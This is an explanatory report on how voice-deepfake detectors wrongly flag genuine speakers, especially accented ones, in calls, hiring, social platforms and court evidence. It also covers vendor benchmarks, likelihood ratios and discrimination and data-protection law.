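The listeners would have cleared 375 of the 483 genuine clips that the detectors flagged, or 78%. They would also have cleared 447 of the 1,424 fakes that the detectors caught. If 50 of every 1,000 calls were fake, the detectors would flag about 270 genuine callers and 42 fakes, and about 60 genuine callers and 29 fakes would still be flagged after review. Whether review is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

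Human reviewers are also less reliable on the genuine clips that most need review, those that detectors have wrongly flagged. Listeners wrongly flagged 22% of these clips, compared with 12% of the genuine clips that the detectors had cleared. Something about the flagged clips, perhaps noise or a flat delivery, seems to mislead both people and detectors.

A real reviewer would probably make more mistakes than these figures suggest. The majority of three people makes fewer mistakes than one person, and a 14.6% error rate for the majority could correspond to as much as 24% for a single listener. The listeners also didn't know what the detectors had decided, whereas a bank employee who sees a red warning next to the caller's name may simply agree with it. Neither study tests this. On the other hand, a better detector than the four in the study would flag fewer genuine clips.

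People who review voices at work usually have other things to do while they listen. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, asked 30 people to judge newsreaders' voices while doing a simple memory task, and found that the task did not generally reduce accuracy. The sample was small, and the memory task was easier than work such as handling an angry customer.

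### What listeners make of an accent

Warren and colleagues asked the listeners whether they had heard anything that affected each decision, and sorted about 21,000 usable answers by theme. About 18% concerned speaking style, which includes accent and choice of words. Many participants didn't believe a computer could produce an accent. One wrote that a heavy accent or a speech impediment "makes it seem more human". Another doubted a computer could imitate a speech disorder.

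This belief protects genuine speakers with strong accents. A reviewer who held it would probably clear many of the South Asian women whom FairSSD's detector flagged, so human review would be more useful for them than for speakers with a standard accent. But the same belief would lead the reviewer to clear accented clones, and a fraudster can choose to copy an accented voice.

The belief that an accent indicates a human speaker is also out of date. One participant took an Irish accent as a sign of a human, then wondered whether the rule might be wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest teaching people what current generators can do and warning them against relying on a single feature. They acknowledge that training people to look for flaws could also make them reject real customers. If reviewers stop treating accents as proof of a human, real speakers with strong accents will lose that protection,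 whatever the effect on overall accuracy.

Other features of second-language speech may count against the speaker. In Warren and colleagues' study, listeners often said they suspected a computer because the voice was flat or dull, and they misjudged most of the genuine clips they described as robotic. A person who reads English carefully, with a narrow range of pitch, could sound robotic to them. Gohsen and colleagues reviewed 12 earlier listening studies and found that participants took stutters and filler words such as "um" as signs of a human, but that odd mispronunciations could suggest a fake. An accent could therefore help or hurt the speaker, depending on whether the listener recognises it as an accent or hears a series of mistakes.

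Only one of those 12 studies examined the speaker's dialect. Separately, an experiment described in the Harvard Business Review (2026) found that accented speech takes more effort to follow and makes speakers seem less warm and trustworthy. The experiment studied engagement with a speaker's ideas, not whether the voice was real, but a reviewer who already distrusts a caller might be quicker to accept a detector's verdict that the voice is synthetic.

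### Call-centre workers taken for bots

Customers accuse call-centre workers of being machines, but published accounts mostly attribute this to scripts. *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI* (Landymore) retells a 2025 Bloomberg report about Jessica Lindsey, who answers calls for American Express. Customers regularly demand to speak to a human, and some hang up even after she coughs or giggles to convince them she is one. A colleague, Seth, estimated that customers ask him about once a week whether he is an AI.

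Seth, a call center worker, partly blames his employer, which requires workers to follow a script exactly. Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI* also describes customers who have often just struggled through an automated menu, so they expect another machine. The report includes workers in Australia, Canada, Greece and the United States. Landymore doesn't mention accent as a reason customers accuse workers of being AI.

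Software that changes accents is a more specific cause. The Washington Post's *Indian call centres are using AI to sound American* (2025) describes a program that alters call centre workers' accents in real time. The outsourcing company Teleperformance introduced it in 2023 at its office in Gurgaon, near New Delhi, and at least 42,000 Indian agents use it.

In Contact Center Pipeline's *Accent Masking Tools* (2026), call-centre trainer Mark Pereira describes two calls in which the agents decided they were talking to a bot and hung up. Each caller's voice sounded normal at first but turned robotic within a minute. One caller kept asking why a claim had been denied, and the other repeated two short requests about an application. Pereira concluded that both were probably calling from other call centres and had switched on accent-masking software.

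Two calls can't show how often this happens, and the repeated phrases misled the agents as much as the robotic sound did. But both callers were people with a real question, and the sound probably came from a tool meant to make them easier to understand. Detectors often flag genuine speech that software has rebuilt, so a detector might well have flagged these callers too.

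## What does a wrongful flag do to a caller, a job applicant or a speaker online?

A wrongful flag can stop a customer from proving their identity by phone, make a job applicant look like an impostor, or reduce the audience for someone's recordings. Genuine callers vastly outnumber synthetic ones, so most flags on a bank's phone line are probably wrong even if the detector is good. The share is even larger for any group that the detector wrongly flags more often. No published case seems to show a person flagged because of an accent or language, but such cases would be hard to find because people rarely learn that a detector has flagged them.

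### Bank and insurance calls

Call-centre detectors usually work while the caller is talking. An abstract published by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, describes a system that scores each two-second piece of a call and flags the audio if a score crosses a preset threshold. It doesn't explain how the scores combine into a verdict on the whole call. If a single bad score were enough, and each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a genuine caller who spoke for a minute would face a risk of

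$$1-0.99^{30}\approx 26\%$$

Scores from the same voice on the same phone line aren't independent, so the real risk would be lower for most callers and concentrated among people whose voices always score close to the threshold.

Pindrop's *Fortune 500 Insurer Detects 97% of Deepfakes and Stops Synthetic Voice Attacks*, a case study by a company that sells detectors, describes how one large US insurer handles flagged calls. The insurer used to give suspicious callers an extra identity check. Now a flag automatically triggers a "do-not-authenticate" policy, which rules out that check and sends the call to the fraud team. The insurer also refuses to enrol flagged callers in its caller-authentication system. A genuine customer therefore loses the quickest way to clear up the mistake. The case study also describes a milder outcome for false positives, a higher level of authentication, but this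 doesn't fit the new policy.

Between January and March 2025, the detector helped block 68 enrolments and 141 authentication attempts at this insurer. Pindrop counts them all as synthetic voices and doesn't report whether any of the callers were genuine.

Other systems leave more to staff. Reality Defender, another vendor, analysed 1.7 million customer calls for a global bank and gave analysts a risk score for each file instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *Pindrop® Protect*, FICO's listing for a related fraud product, describes a risk score that is combined with other fraud data and can determine where a call goes, whether the caller faces extra checks and whether staff open a case. None of these vendors describes a bank freezing an account on a detector's score alone, but a score that feeds into a fraud case could contribute to a freeze.

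### Why most flags on a phone line are wrong

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 use a synthetic voice. Its detector catches 95% of the synthetic calls and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It therefore flags 95 synthetic calls and 999 genuine ones, and only 8.7% of its flags are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of calls that are synthetic, $s$ the share of synthetic calls that the detector catches and $f$ its false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

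$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose one group makes 10,000 of these calls, with the same proportion of fakes, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the group's genuine calls. If the overall rate is still 1%, the rate for everyone else is about 0.56%.

| Callers | Calls | Synthetic calls caught | Genuine calls flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
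| Group with a 5% false positive rate | 10,000 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 1.9% |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 85.5 | 499.5 | 14.6% |

The group makes a tenth of the calls and receives half of the wrongful flags, but a bank that checks only its overall rate of wrongful flags will see 1%. This hypothetical gap is also smaller than some measured ones. With one detector, Yadav and colleagues found rates of 27.5% for South Asian women and 0.9% for Canadian women.

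The proportion of fakes in the example is realistic. Pindrop put the 2024 fraud rate at one in 4,359 calls for insurers and 0.17% of calls for banks, including calls from fraudsters who used their own voices. Even if all of those calls had used synthetic speech, only 2.1% of the example detector's flags would have been correct at an insurer and 13.9% at a bank. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that voice-clone attacks on banks are increasing rapidly but aren't yet universal. If such attacks grew to 1% of calls, about half of the flags would be correct.

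Wrongful flags could affect many people. *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B* (Singal, 2026) reports a forecast that voice detection checks will approach 5.5 billion a year by 2028. At a 1% false positive rate, that would mean up to 55 million wrongful flags a year.

Evered's teaching case in *Spotting Unintended Harms of Algorithmic Bias* separates two kinds of harm from biased systems. Allocational harm is the loss of something definite, such as a payment that doesn't go through. Representational harm is damage to how people see a group, which is slower and harder to measure. A fraud team that hears one accent in half of its flagged calls might come to associate that accent with fraud, even though nearly all of those callers are innocent.

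### Remote job interviews

Detectors are also available for video meetings. Biometric Update's *Pindrop makes Pulse for Meetings deepfake detection tool generally available* reports that Pindrop's tool works in Zoom, Webex and Microsoft Teams. According to Pindrop's *Video conferencing security when you need it most*, the tool checks audio and video throughout a meeting and adds voice authentication and location signals. It is meant to confirm that a participant is a real person, the right person and in the right place. The insurer in the case study counts interviews and hiring among the places attackers might target next.

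No published account seems to describe what employers do after a detector flags an applicant. An interviewer could ask the candidate to turn off noise removal or move to another device, or could choose somebody else. An applicant is in a weaker position than a bank customer because the employer has no earlier recording or account history to check against. A genuine candidate with an unfamiliar accent who joins from abroad could trigger both a voice alert and a location alert, and the interviewer might take the second as confirmation of the first.

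### Recordings on social platforms

The clearest documented wrongful flags come from social media. Sixth Tone's *The Chinese Voice Actor Forced to Prove He's Human* profiles Shen Anyu, a voice actor in eastern China whose narration of a popular video was used to make AI clones. Since 2025, platforms have flagged Shen's real recordings as synthetic. A flag can remove a video from recommendation feeds, which cuts its views and the income of the client who commissioned it. Shen has recorded five videos in a year to prove that his voice is human.

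When one client complained, a platform's agent apologised and said they had heard the voice so often that they assumed it was AI-generated. Sixth Tone doesn't report whether software, a moderator or both first flagged the recordings, and there is no sign that Shen's accent was a factor. The case suggests that people who sound like a widely used synthetic voice may be wrongly flagged whatever their accent.

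Platforms offer some review. YouTube, for example, has a person examine appealed decisions, though this policy covers content decisions in general and isn't specific to voices. Human review helps only if the reviewer can recognise genuine speech, and listeners in recent tests often couldn't.

### What vendors disclose

Ahmed (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark Results*, says that every vendor advertises around 99% accuracy but almost none of the figures are comparable. Vendors choose their own test recordings and thresholds, and can train on the test samples. Ahmed runs Resemble AI, which sells a detector and ranked first in the independent benchmark that Ahmed recommends as a remedy.

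That benchmark comes from Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI. It keeps the correct labels private and scores each detector at its default threshold on 2,262 genuine and 2,262 synthetic clips. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* gives the results for an earlier round, and Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, reproduce those of October 2026. Their company came first. These are nine of the 18 commercial entries:

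| Detector | Genuine clips flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Corsound AI | 1.0% | 23.1% |
| Aurigin AI | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| DetectifAI | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% |

Five of the 18 detectors flagged less than 1% of genuine clips, and half flagged 2.4% or more. Corsound AI and Reality Defender each rejected more than a tenth of the files, so their rates cover only the files they accepted. Reality Defender's very high rate might be partly due to a default threshold that doesn't suit its scores. That would matter less to a bank that uses the scores directly.

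An update to a detector can also reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Between June and October, the share of fakes that Aurigin AI's entry missed fell from 5.0% to 1.1%, while its rate of wrongful flags rose from 1.5% to 2.4%. A customer whose voice a detector accepted one month could be wrongly flagged in a later one.

All the Podonos clips are in English. The genuine ones come from VCTK, whose speakers have a range of accents, and from two collections of people reading aloud, but Podonos doesn't publish rates by accent. All three collections are public, so some detectors may have trained on them. Podonos has made versions of the clips that imitate phone lines, but there are no published results for them yet. On another leaderboard, DFBench (2025), the leading system, Resemble AI, was 94.4% accurate on genuine speech, so it flagged 5.6% of genuine clips.

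Vendors' own figures are lower. Pindrop claims less than 1% false positives for its contact-centre product, based on its own analysis of customers' calls in late 2025. That figure is for the detector combined with other authentication tools, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the 6.2% from Podonos. Counting wrongful flags in live calls requires establishing which flagged callers were genuine, and Pindrop doesn't explain how it did this.

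An older test shows how much the threshold matters to the person flagged. For NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* (2024), journalists submitted 84 English clips, about half genuine and half cloned from the same three reporters. AI Voice Detector, one of three commercial tools tested, misjudged 20 clips when it counted any score of 60% or more as AI-generated. The company then began to label scores between 20% and 80% as inconclusive, which reduced the errors to five but left 32 clips without a verdict. Another vendor, AI or Not, updated its model after the test, and the new version caught most of the clones but flagged more real voices.

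### A fairness study of American speakers

The most detailed fairness claim by a vendor comes from *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Resemble AI and Deutsche Telekom. The researchers recorded native speakers of US English from 30 states, aged 20 to 55, reading 640 sentences, and cloned their voices with eight programs. For each comparison, such as men against women, they calculated the 99% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy. Every interval fell within two percentage points of zero, so they called the groups equivalent.

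Overall accuracy understates the difference in wrongful flags. Half of the clips were synthetic, and the detector caught nearly all of them, so about 154 of its 177 errors were genuine clips flagged as synthetic. Combining genuine and synthetic clips into one accuracy figure therefore roughly halves any gap in wrongful flags. The detector was 98.7% accurate for speakers from east of the Mississippi and 97.7% accurate for those from the west. If it missed the same share of synthetic clips in both regions, it flagged about 2.1% of the eastern speakers' genuine clips and 4.1% of the western speakers'. The 99% interval for that gap runs from about 0.7 to 3.3 points, which would fail the study's test.

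These rates are estimates from rounded figures. The method also treats clips as independent, although each speaker may have supplied many, and east and west of a river are crude stand-ins for accent. According to a summary of the study by Müller, TB and Ahmed (2026), it doesn't cover other languages or non-US accents, so it gives no evidence on whether the detector treats an Indian or Nigerian speaker of English fairly. Unusually, Neural Defend has published counts of wrongful flags by language, though it ran those tests itself.

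### Why there are no known cases involving accent

Shen's case came to light because people who post recordings can see the platform's label on them. Callers usually can't see that a call has been flagged. They hear that the bank can't verify them, and may blame a bad line or a forgotten password. If they give up, the bank's records look much the same as they would for a fraudster who gave up. Job applicants also rarely learn why they were rejected.

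Even an organisation that wanted to find such cases would have trouble, because it would have to confirm which flagged callers were genuine and know their accents or first languages. Banks have little reason to record accents or first languages. Vendors hold scores from many clients but may not have the outcomes of the investigations. A single case would also prove little, because nobody can tell from one flag whether the accent, the phone or chance caused it.

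The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that wrongful flags linked to accent don't happen, but it gives no reason to think they are common, especially as the best commercial detectors now flag very few genuine clips in English.

### The parallel with detectors of machine-written text

Wrongful flags have a longer record with detectors of machine-written text, because many schools and universities use them and students find out when they are accused. In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven of these detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for the TOEFL, an English exam. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays machine-written, but they were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words.

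Newer results show smaller disparities. *Is AI Text Detection Biased?* (Stowe, 2026) reports tests of 16 systems on about 41,700 student essays. Most systems were more likely to flag essays by English-language learners, but usually by a small margin. Only 12 of the 64 combinations of system and student characteristic showed effects that were both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Seven systems disproportionately flagged non-white English-language learners, while only one disproportionately flagged white English-language learners, so separate averages for race and language would have understated the problem. More accurate systems tended to be less biased.

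Stowe works for Pindrop, and no comparable study of the company's voice detector seems to be public. The text results can't predict a speech detector's errors, since text detectors analyse wording and speech detectors mainly analyse sound. But they show that detectors can penalise people who use a second language, and that the size of the penalty differs greatly between systems. A student can also answer an accusation with drafts and notes, while a caller has no similar evidence.

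### Discrimination law

Accent isn't itself a protected characteristic in the main discrimination laws of the US, the UK or the EU, so someone who was flagged would usually have to link their accent to race, ethnic origin or national origin. This is easier with a Nigerian or Polish accent than with a regional one. Few organisations would flag an accent on purpose, so the most likely claim is indirect discrimination (disparate impact in the US), where a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage. The organisation can then try to justify the rule, most obviously as a way to prevent fraud. The dispute would probably be about whether another detector, threshold or follow-up check would have prevented fraud with less harm.

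In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers hiring. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's is evidence of disparate impact. This rule would miss most gaps in wrongful flags because it compares pass rates. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of one group and 5% of another, their pass rates are 99% and 95%, a ratio of 0.96. The 0.9% and 27.5% from FairSSD give a ratio of 0.73, which is below the four-fifths threshold. Smaller gaps can still support a claim if they are statistically and practically significant, but an applicant would need data that only the employer or vendor has. An April 2025 executive order also told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, so applicants may have to sue privately. Some states go further than federal law, and since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using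 AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

US law gives a bank's callers less protection against unequal effects. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers credit, so it doesn't apply to every call, and the federal law against racial discrimination in contracts requires proof of intent. People who stutter or have dysarthria have stronger protection, because the Americans with Disabilities Act covers banks and insurance offices and requires reasonable changes to their procedures.

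The UK's Equality Act 2010 covers both employers and service providers. It defines race to include nationality and ethnic or national origins, and it requires reasonable adjustments for disabled people. The EU's Race Equality Directive also covers both jobs and services, but it protects ethnic origin and not nationality.

### Rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, which can include fraud monitoring. People can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision if it is based on a contract or consent. A rejected job application would probably count as a significant effect. A long lockout from an account might too, but it is less clear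 whether one failed phone call would.

Organisations often say that a person made the final decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a detector's score if a fraud team or recruiter nearly always follows it. The UK has since loosened its version of the GDPR's Article 22 to let organisations automate more decisions. For significant decisions, they must still give people information, a chance to object and access to human review. The US has no general federal equivalent.

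Müller and colleagues also argue that, under the GDPR, a detector whose accuracy varied with a caller's words or identity would be processing more personal data than it needs. This is a vendor's reading of the law. But a detector can give uneven results without identifying anyone, because some voices resemble the synthetic speech it was trained on.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter applications or evaluate job candidates as high-risk, but it exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit scoring. A detector used in an interview might therefore fall under stricter rules than the same detector used in a bank. The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to give reasons when they remove or demote a post and to disclose any use of automation. Larger platforms must also provide a free complaints process that doesn't rely on automation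 alone. A voice actor in Shen's position would have these rights in the EU, whereas platforms in the US have wide legal freedom to moderate as they choose.

### How to contest a flag

A wrongly flagged caller can first try to prove who they are another way, such as by visiting a branch, confirming the call in the bank's app or calling back from a different phone. Turning off noise removal or accent software may help, because detectors often flag speech that software has rebuilt. The caller can also write down the time of the call and ask whether an automated voice check affected the outcome and whether a person can review it.

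In the UK and the EU, a flagged caller can make a subject access request, which is normally free, for the recording and any score attached to it. The organisation usually has a month to reply, though it may withhold details that would help fraudsters. A bank customer in the UK who is unhappy with the response can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

A job applicant can ask for a second interview on different equipment or in person, and an applicant with a speech impairment can ask for an adjustment before the interview. In the US, applicants have 180 days to file a discrimination charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or 300 in states with their own agency. Someone whose recording a platform has flagged should appeal and keep the original, unedited audio, including mistakes and repeated takes. These files can help show that the recording is real, much as drafts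 can help show that a student wrote an essay, but only people who record themselves will have them.

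## What happens when a detector's verdict is used as evidence?

When a recording is used as evidence, wrongly flagging it as synthetic can make the person who supplied it look like a forger, or lead a court to ignore evidence that would have helped someone. No published case seems to show a court reaching the wrong result because a detector flagged a genuine voice. In the best-documented disputes, either the detectors disagreed or nobody used one. How much a flag should count depends on how often the detector flags genuine speakers like the one on the recording, and nobody has measured that for most accents and languages.

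### The Thiagarajan recordings

In April 2023, K. Annamalai, who led India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) in the state of Tamil Nadu, released a noisy 26-second clip in which a voice that sounded like Palanivel Thiagarajan, the state's finance minister, accused members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called the clip fabricated. Annamalai then released a clearer 56-second clip, in which the voice disparaged Thiagarajan's party and praised the BJP. Thiagarajan denounced it as the work of a "blackmail gang".

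Thiagarajan was the first to use technical evidence. According to The South First's *PTR responds* (2023), the minister's denial came with two analyses of the noisy clip, and The Hindu quotes him as saying that the analysis "clearly shows it is not authentic". The argument relied on distortions in the sound, but genuine recordings of poor quality also have distortions.

For Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023), journalists sent both clips to Witness, a human rights group that connects reporters with forensic specialists. Three teams examined them:

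| Analysts | Method | Noisy 26-second clip | Clearer 56-second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia (detection company) | Human listening, then its own detector | Inconclusive | Authentic, with 87% confidence |
| University of Naples Federico II | Comparison with 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's speeches | Matched at first, then drifted away, possibly because of noise | Authentic |
| Reality Defender (detection company) | Detectors and human experts | Very likely fake | Likely authentic |

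Nobody has established whether the noisy clip is genuine. If it is, Reality Defender wrongly flagged it, and that verdict would have helped a politician disown real words and made the person who released them look like a forger. If it's a fake, the other two teams failed to identify it. Reality Defender argued that several words were lost, as if a voice converter had failed to reproduce them or they had been dropped deliberately to make the clip seem real. That reasoning is weak, because background noise can also obscure words, and almost any recording could be said to have been altered to seem real.

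The clearer clip is in English with a southern Indian accent, and Swarajya quotes the noisy one in English too, although people often describe both as Tamil recordings. The accent counted as evidence that the clearer clip was genuine. Rijul Gupta, DeepMedia's chief executive, said it would be extremely difficult for text-to-speech systems at the time to produce that accent so well. Reality Defender also listed native pronunciation as a sign of a human speaker. This argument was reasonable in 2023, but it weakens as speech generators improve.

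Annamalai later responded differently to a similar clip. Swarajya reports that supporters of Thiagarajan's party shared audio of Annamalai's voice, which Annamalai said someone had cut and pasted from a podcast. He published a video that played the clip and the podcast one after the other, so listeners could check his claim without trusting any detector.

### Disputes that detectors didn't settle

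Witness also arranged an analysis of an Arabic recording from Sudan in 2023. Rumours had spread that Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, who leads the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, was dead. When his Twitter account posted a voice message, users speculated that it was synthetic. The analysts judged it very likely authentic. Rest of World doesn't report which tools they used or how those tools perform on genuine Sudanese Arabic. Sam Gregory, who directs Witness, described cases in Myanmar where the army dismissed real evidence of human rights violations as fake. A detector that often flags genuine speech would help an army do this.

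The best-known wrongful accusation of making a deepfake involved video and no detector. In 2021, police in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, accused a mother of faking images of her daughter's cheerleading rivals, including a video of a teenager vaping. News outlets around the world repeated the claim. An officer had judged the video by eye, and specialists who later examined it doubted it was fake. Prosecutors dropped the deepfake allegation, though a jury later convicted the mother of harassment over anonymous messages. A detector might have corrected the officer, but if it had wrongly agreed with him, the accusation would have been harder to challenge.

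A baseless claim of fakery can also sway a civil trial. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told a New York jury that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The jury found for the defendant, but a federal judge overturned the result. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, cites the case as proof that judges can already control such arguments. Judges would find this harder if the lawyer had a detector's printout, because the argument would then have some basis.

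Courts can also mistake fabricated recordings for genuine ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes a federal case in Texas in which prosecutors obtained an indictment using fabricated audiovisual material from an informant, then later dropped the case. Nothing public suggests that a forensic examination caught the fabrication, and nobody has shown that the informant used AI.

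### What a flag is worth

DeepMedia's "87% confidence" is a poor way to give evidence. The probability that a recording is genuine depends on everything else in the case, such as who had a motive to forge it, and weighing all that is the court's job. An expert can instead report how much more probable the detector's result would be if the recording were synthetic than if it were genuine. Forensic scientists call this the likelihood ratio:

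$$\mathrm{LR}=\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{synthetic})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{genuine})}$$

The court multiplies the odds it held before by this ratio:

$$\text{odds after}=\mathrm{LR}\times\text{odds before}$$

A likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the probability that the recording is fake, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that it is genuine. When the result is simply a flag, the ratio is the share of fakes that the detector catches divided by its false positive rate. That false positive rate must be measured on genuine speech from people like the speaker on the recording.

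At its high threshold, the one usable detector that Yadav and colleagues tested caught 92% of the ASVspoof fakes. Suppose a judge thinks, from the other evidence, that there is a 20% chance a recording is fake (odds of 1 to 4), and the detector then flags it.

| Genuine speakers used for comparison | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Chance of forgery after the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
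| Canadian women | 0.9% | 102 | 96% |
| US women | 2.3% | 40 | 91% |
| South Asian men | 6.8% | 14 | 77% |
| South Asian women | 27.5% | 3.3 | 46% |

An expert who tested the detector on Canadian women and then testified about a South Asian woman's recording would overstate the strength of the evidence about thirtyfold. A judge who initially thought forgery unlikely would become nearly certain of it, when the flag should have made forgery only about as likely as not. The doubts about the study also apply to these figures.

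False flags weaken a verdict of "genuine" much less than a verdict of "fake". The absence of a flag is 12 times as probable for a genuine recording of a Canadian woman as for a fake, and nine times as probable for a genuine recording of a South Asian woman. So a detector's clean verdicts can still be useful for a group it often flags, even when its flags are nearly worthless.

A flag doesn't show how far the score was above the threshold, so an expert would do better to calculate the ratio from the score itself. In the invented example in the first section, genuine scores centre on −2 and synthetic scores on +2, so a score of 1 is $e^4\approx 55$ times as probable for a synthetic recording. If only a group's genuine scores are one point higher, the ratio falls to 4.5. If its synthetic scores are also one point higher, the ratio falls to 1, and the same score is no evidence either way. An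 expert therefore needs clones of similar speakers as well as genuine recordings of them.

### Finding comparable speakers

A suitable reference set would match the disputed recording in language, accent, recording conditions, and the speaker's sex and approximate age. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) lists language, the likely type of synthesizer, channel, compression, later processing, length and background noise among the factors to match. It doesn't mention accent, sex or age, but FairSSD's results suggest that an expert should check these too.

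The set also has to be large. If a detector flags none of $n$ independent genuine recordings, its false positive rate for that population could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. With 30 recordings and no flags, the rate could be 10%. If the detector catches 95% of fakes, the expert could defend a likelihood ratio of only about 9.5. Defending a ratio of 95 would take about 300 recordings, from nearly as many speakers. For many accents, no collection with that many speakers exists, and an expert working on one case is unlikely to be able to build one.

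The Naples team avoided part of this problem by comparing the clips with Thiagarajan's own speech, so the accent was the same on both sides. But their reference audio came from clean recordings of public speeches, and the disputed clip was a noisy recording of what sounded like a conversation. A difference could therefore come from the setting, as it did between sessions in the forensic vowel study by Yang and colleagues.

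Malinka and colleagues recommend that a laboratory call a recording's origin inconclusive, rather than infer it from a raw score, if it can't get representative recordings. This is the right advice for the expert, and it would mean fewer wrongful flags for speakers of less-studied languages, but they would also get less help when somebody has cloned their voice.

### Two Czech voice examiners

Courts also hear from human examiners, who compare a disputed recording with a known one by listening, measuring the sound and running speaker-comparison software. Malinka and colleagues tested two of the three people who routinely did this kind of casework in the Czech Republic. The examiners listened through headphones, without tools or reference recordings, and labeled each sentence genuine or synthetic. Each recording had four sentences, which were either all genuine, all synthetic, or three genuine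 and one synthetic. The synthetic speech came from YourTTS, an open-source program released in 2022, and from a 2024 version of ElevenLabs.

The English part used nine public figures and the Czech part used four. These are the numbers of Czech sentences that each examiner labelled synthetic:

| Czech sentences | Examiner A | Examiner B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, in entirely genuine recordings (16) | 0 | 11 |
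| Genuine, beside one synthetic sentence (24) | 1 | 14 |
| YourTTS, whole recording synthetic (16) | 13 | 14 |
| ElevenLabs, whole recording synthetic (16) | 4 | 16 |

Examiner B caught every ElevenLabs sentence but wrongly flagged 11 of the 16 sentences in the genuine recordings. For this kind of fake, a "synthetic" verdict from B has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, so it would hardly change a court's view. Examiner A caught a quarter of the ElevenLabs sentences and wrongly flagged none of the genuine ones, but 16 sentences are too few to show that A is more reliable. Even if the sentences were independent, A's true rate of wrongful flags could be as high as 17%, which would also give a ratio of about 1.5.

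The examiners seem to have known when they were guessing, since they reported low certainty for all of their wrongful flags, 25 by B and one by A. The task forced them to choose, but in a real case they could have declined to give an opinion. The researchers had also run noise reduction on every recording, which may have made some genuine speech sound processed.

In the entirely synthetic ElevenLabs recordings, the examiners caught 65% of the sentences in English, their second language, and 63% in Czech, so an unfamiliar language doesn't explain the fakes they missed. Malinka and colleagues didn't test accents, and with only two examiners, they don't claim to know how often others would make these errors.

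Examiner A then worked through the 20 Czech recordings as in a real case, with the usual software and a separate genuine recording of each speaker. A knew that some were synthetic and was told to consider this. The software also reports a likelihood ratio, but for whether the same person is speaking in both recordings. The four genuine recordings got ratios from 3.1 to 388, and A flagged none of them as possibly synthetic. Two of the four entirely synthetic ElevenLabs recordings got ratios within the same range, 14.9 and 32.7, and A didn't flag those either.

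An expert can truthfully tell a court that the evidence favours the same speaker even when that person never said the words. A court given a likelihood ratio therefore needs to know whether it concerns who the speaker is or whether the speech is synthetic. Malinka and colleagues want laboratories to report these as separate conclusions, but they know of no established forensic procedure that does so.

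### What American courts require

American federal courts apply different tests to a recording and to an expert's opinion about it. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. Testimony from someone who heard the conversation is usually enough. A wrongful flag therefore rarely keeps a genuine recording out of a trial today. The opposing side can still present the flag to the jury, and jurors may then give the recording little weight.

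The expert faces a stricter test under Rule 702. The party offering the expert must persuade the judge that it's more likely than not that the testimony will help, rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Judges commonly ask about a method's known error rate. For a voice detector, a lawyer can ask which speakers that rate was measured on, since a 1% rate on English audiobooks wouldn't establish the rate for a Nigerian or Vietnamese speaker.

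A police officer could upload a recording to a commercial website and testify to the percentage it gives, with no expert involved. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin considers the American rules of evidence mostly adequate but thinks they don't squarely prevent this kind of testimony, according to the abstract of his article in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

The judiciary's advisory committee on evidence drafted Rule 707 to close the gap by applying the Rule 702 standards to machine output offered without an expert. The law firm Proskauer reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and that the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The firm also reports that the committee revised the text on May 7, 2026, but chose not to publish it again yet.

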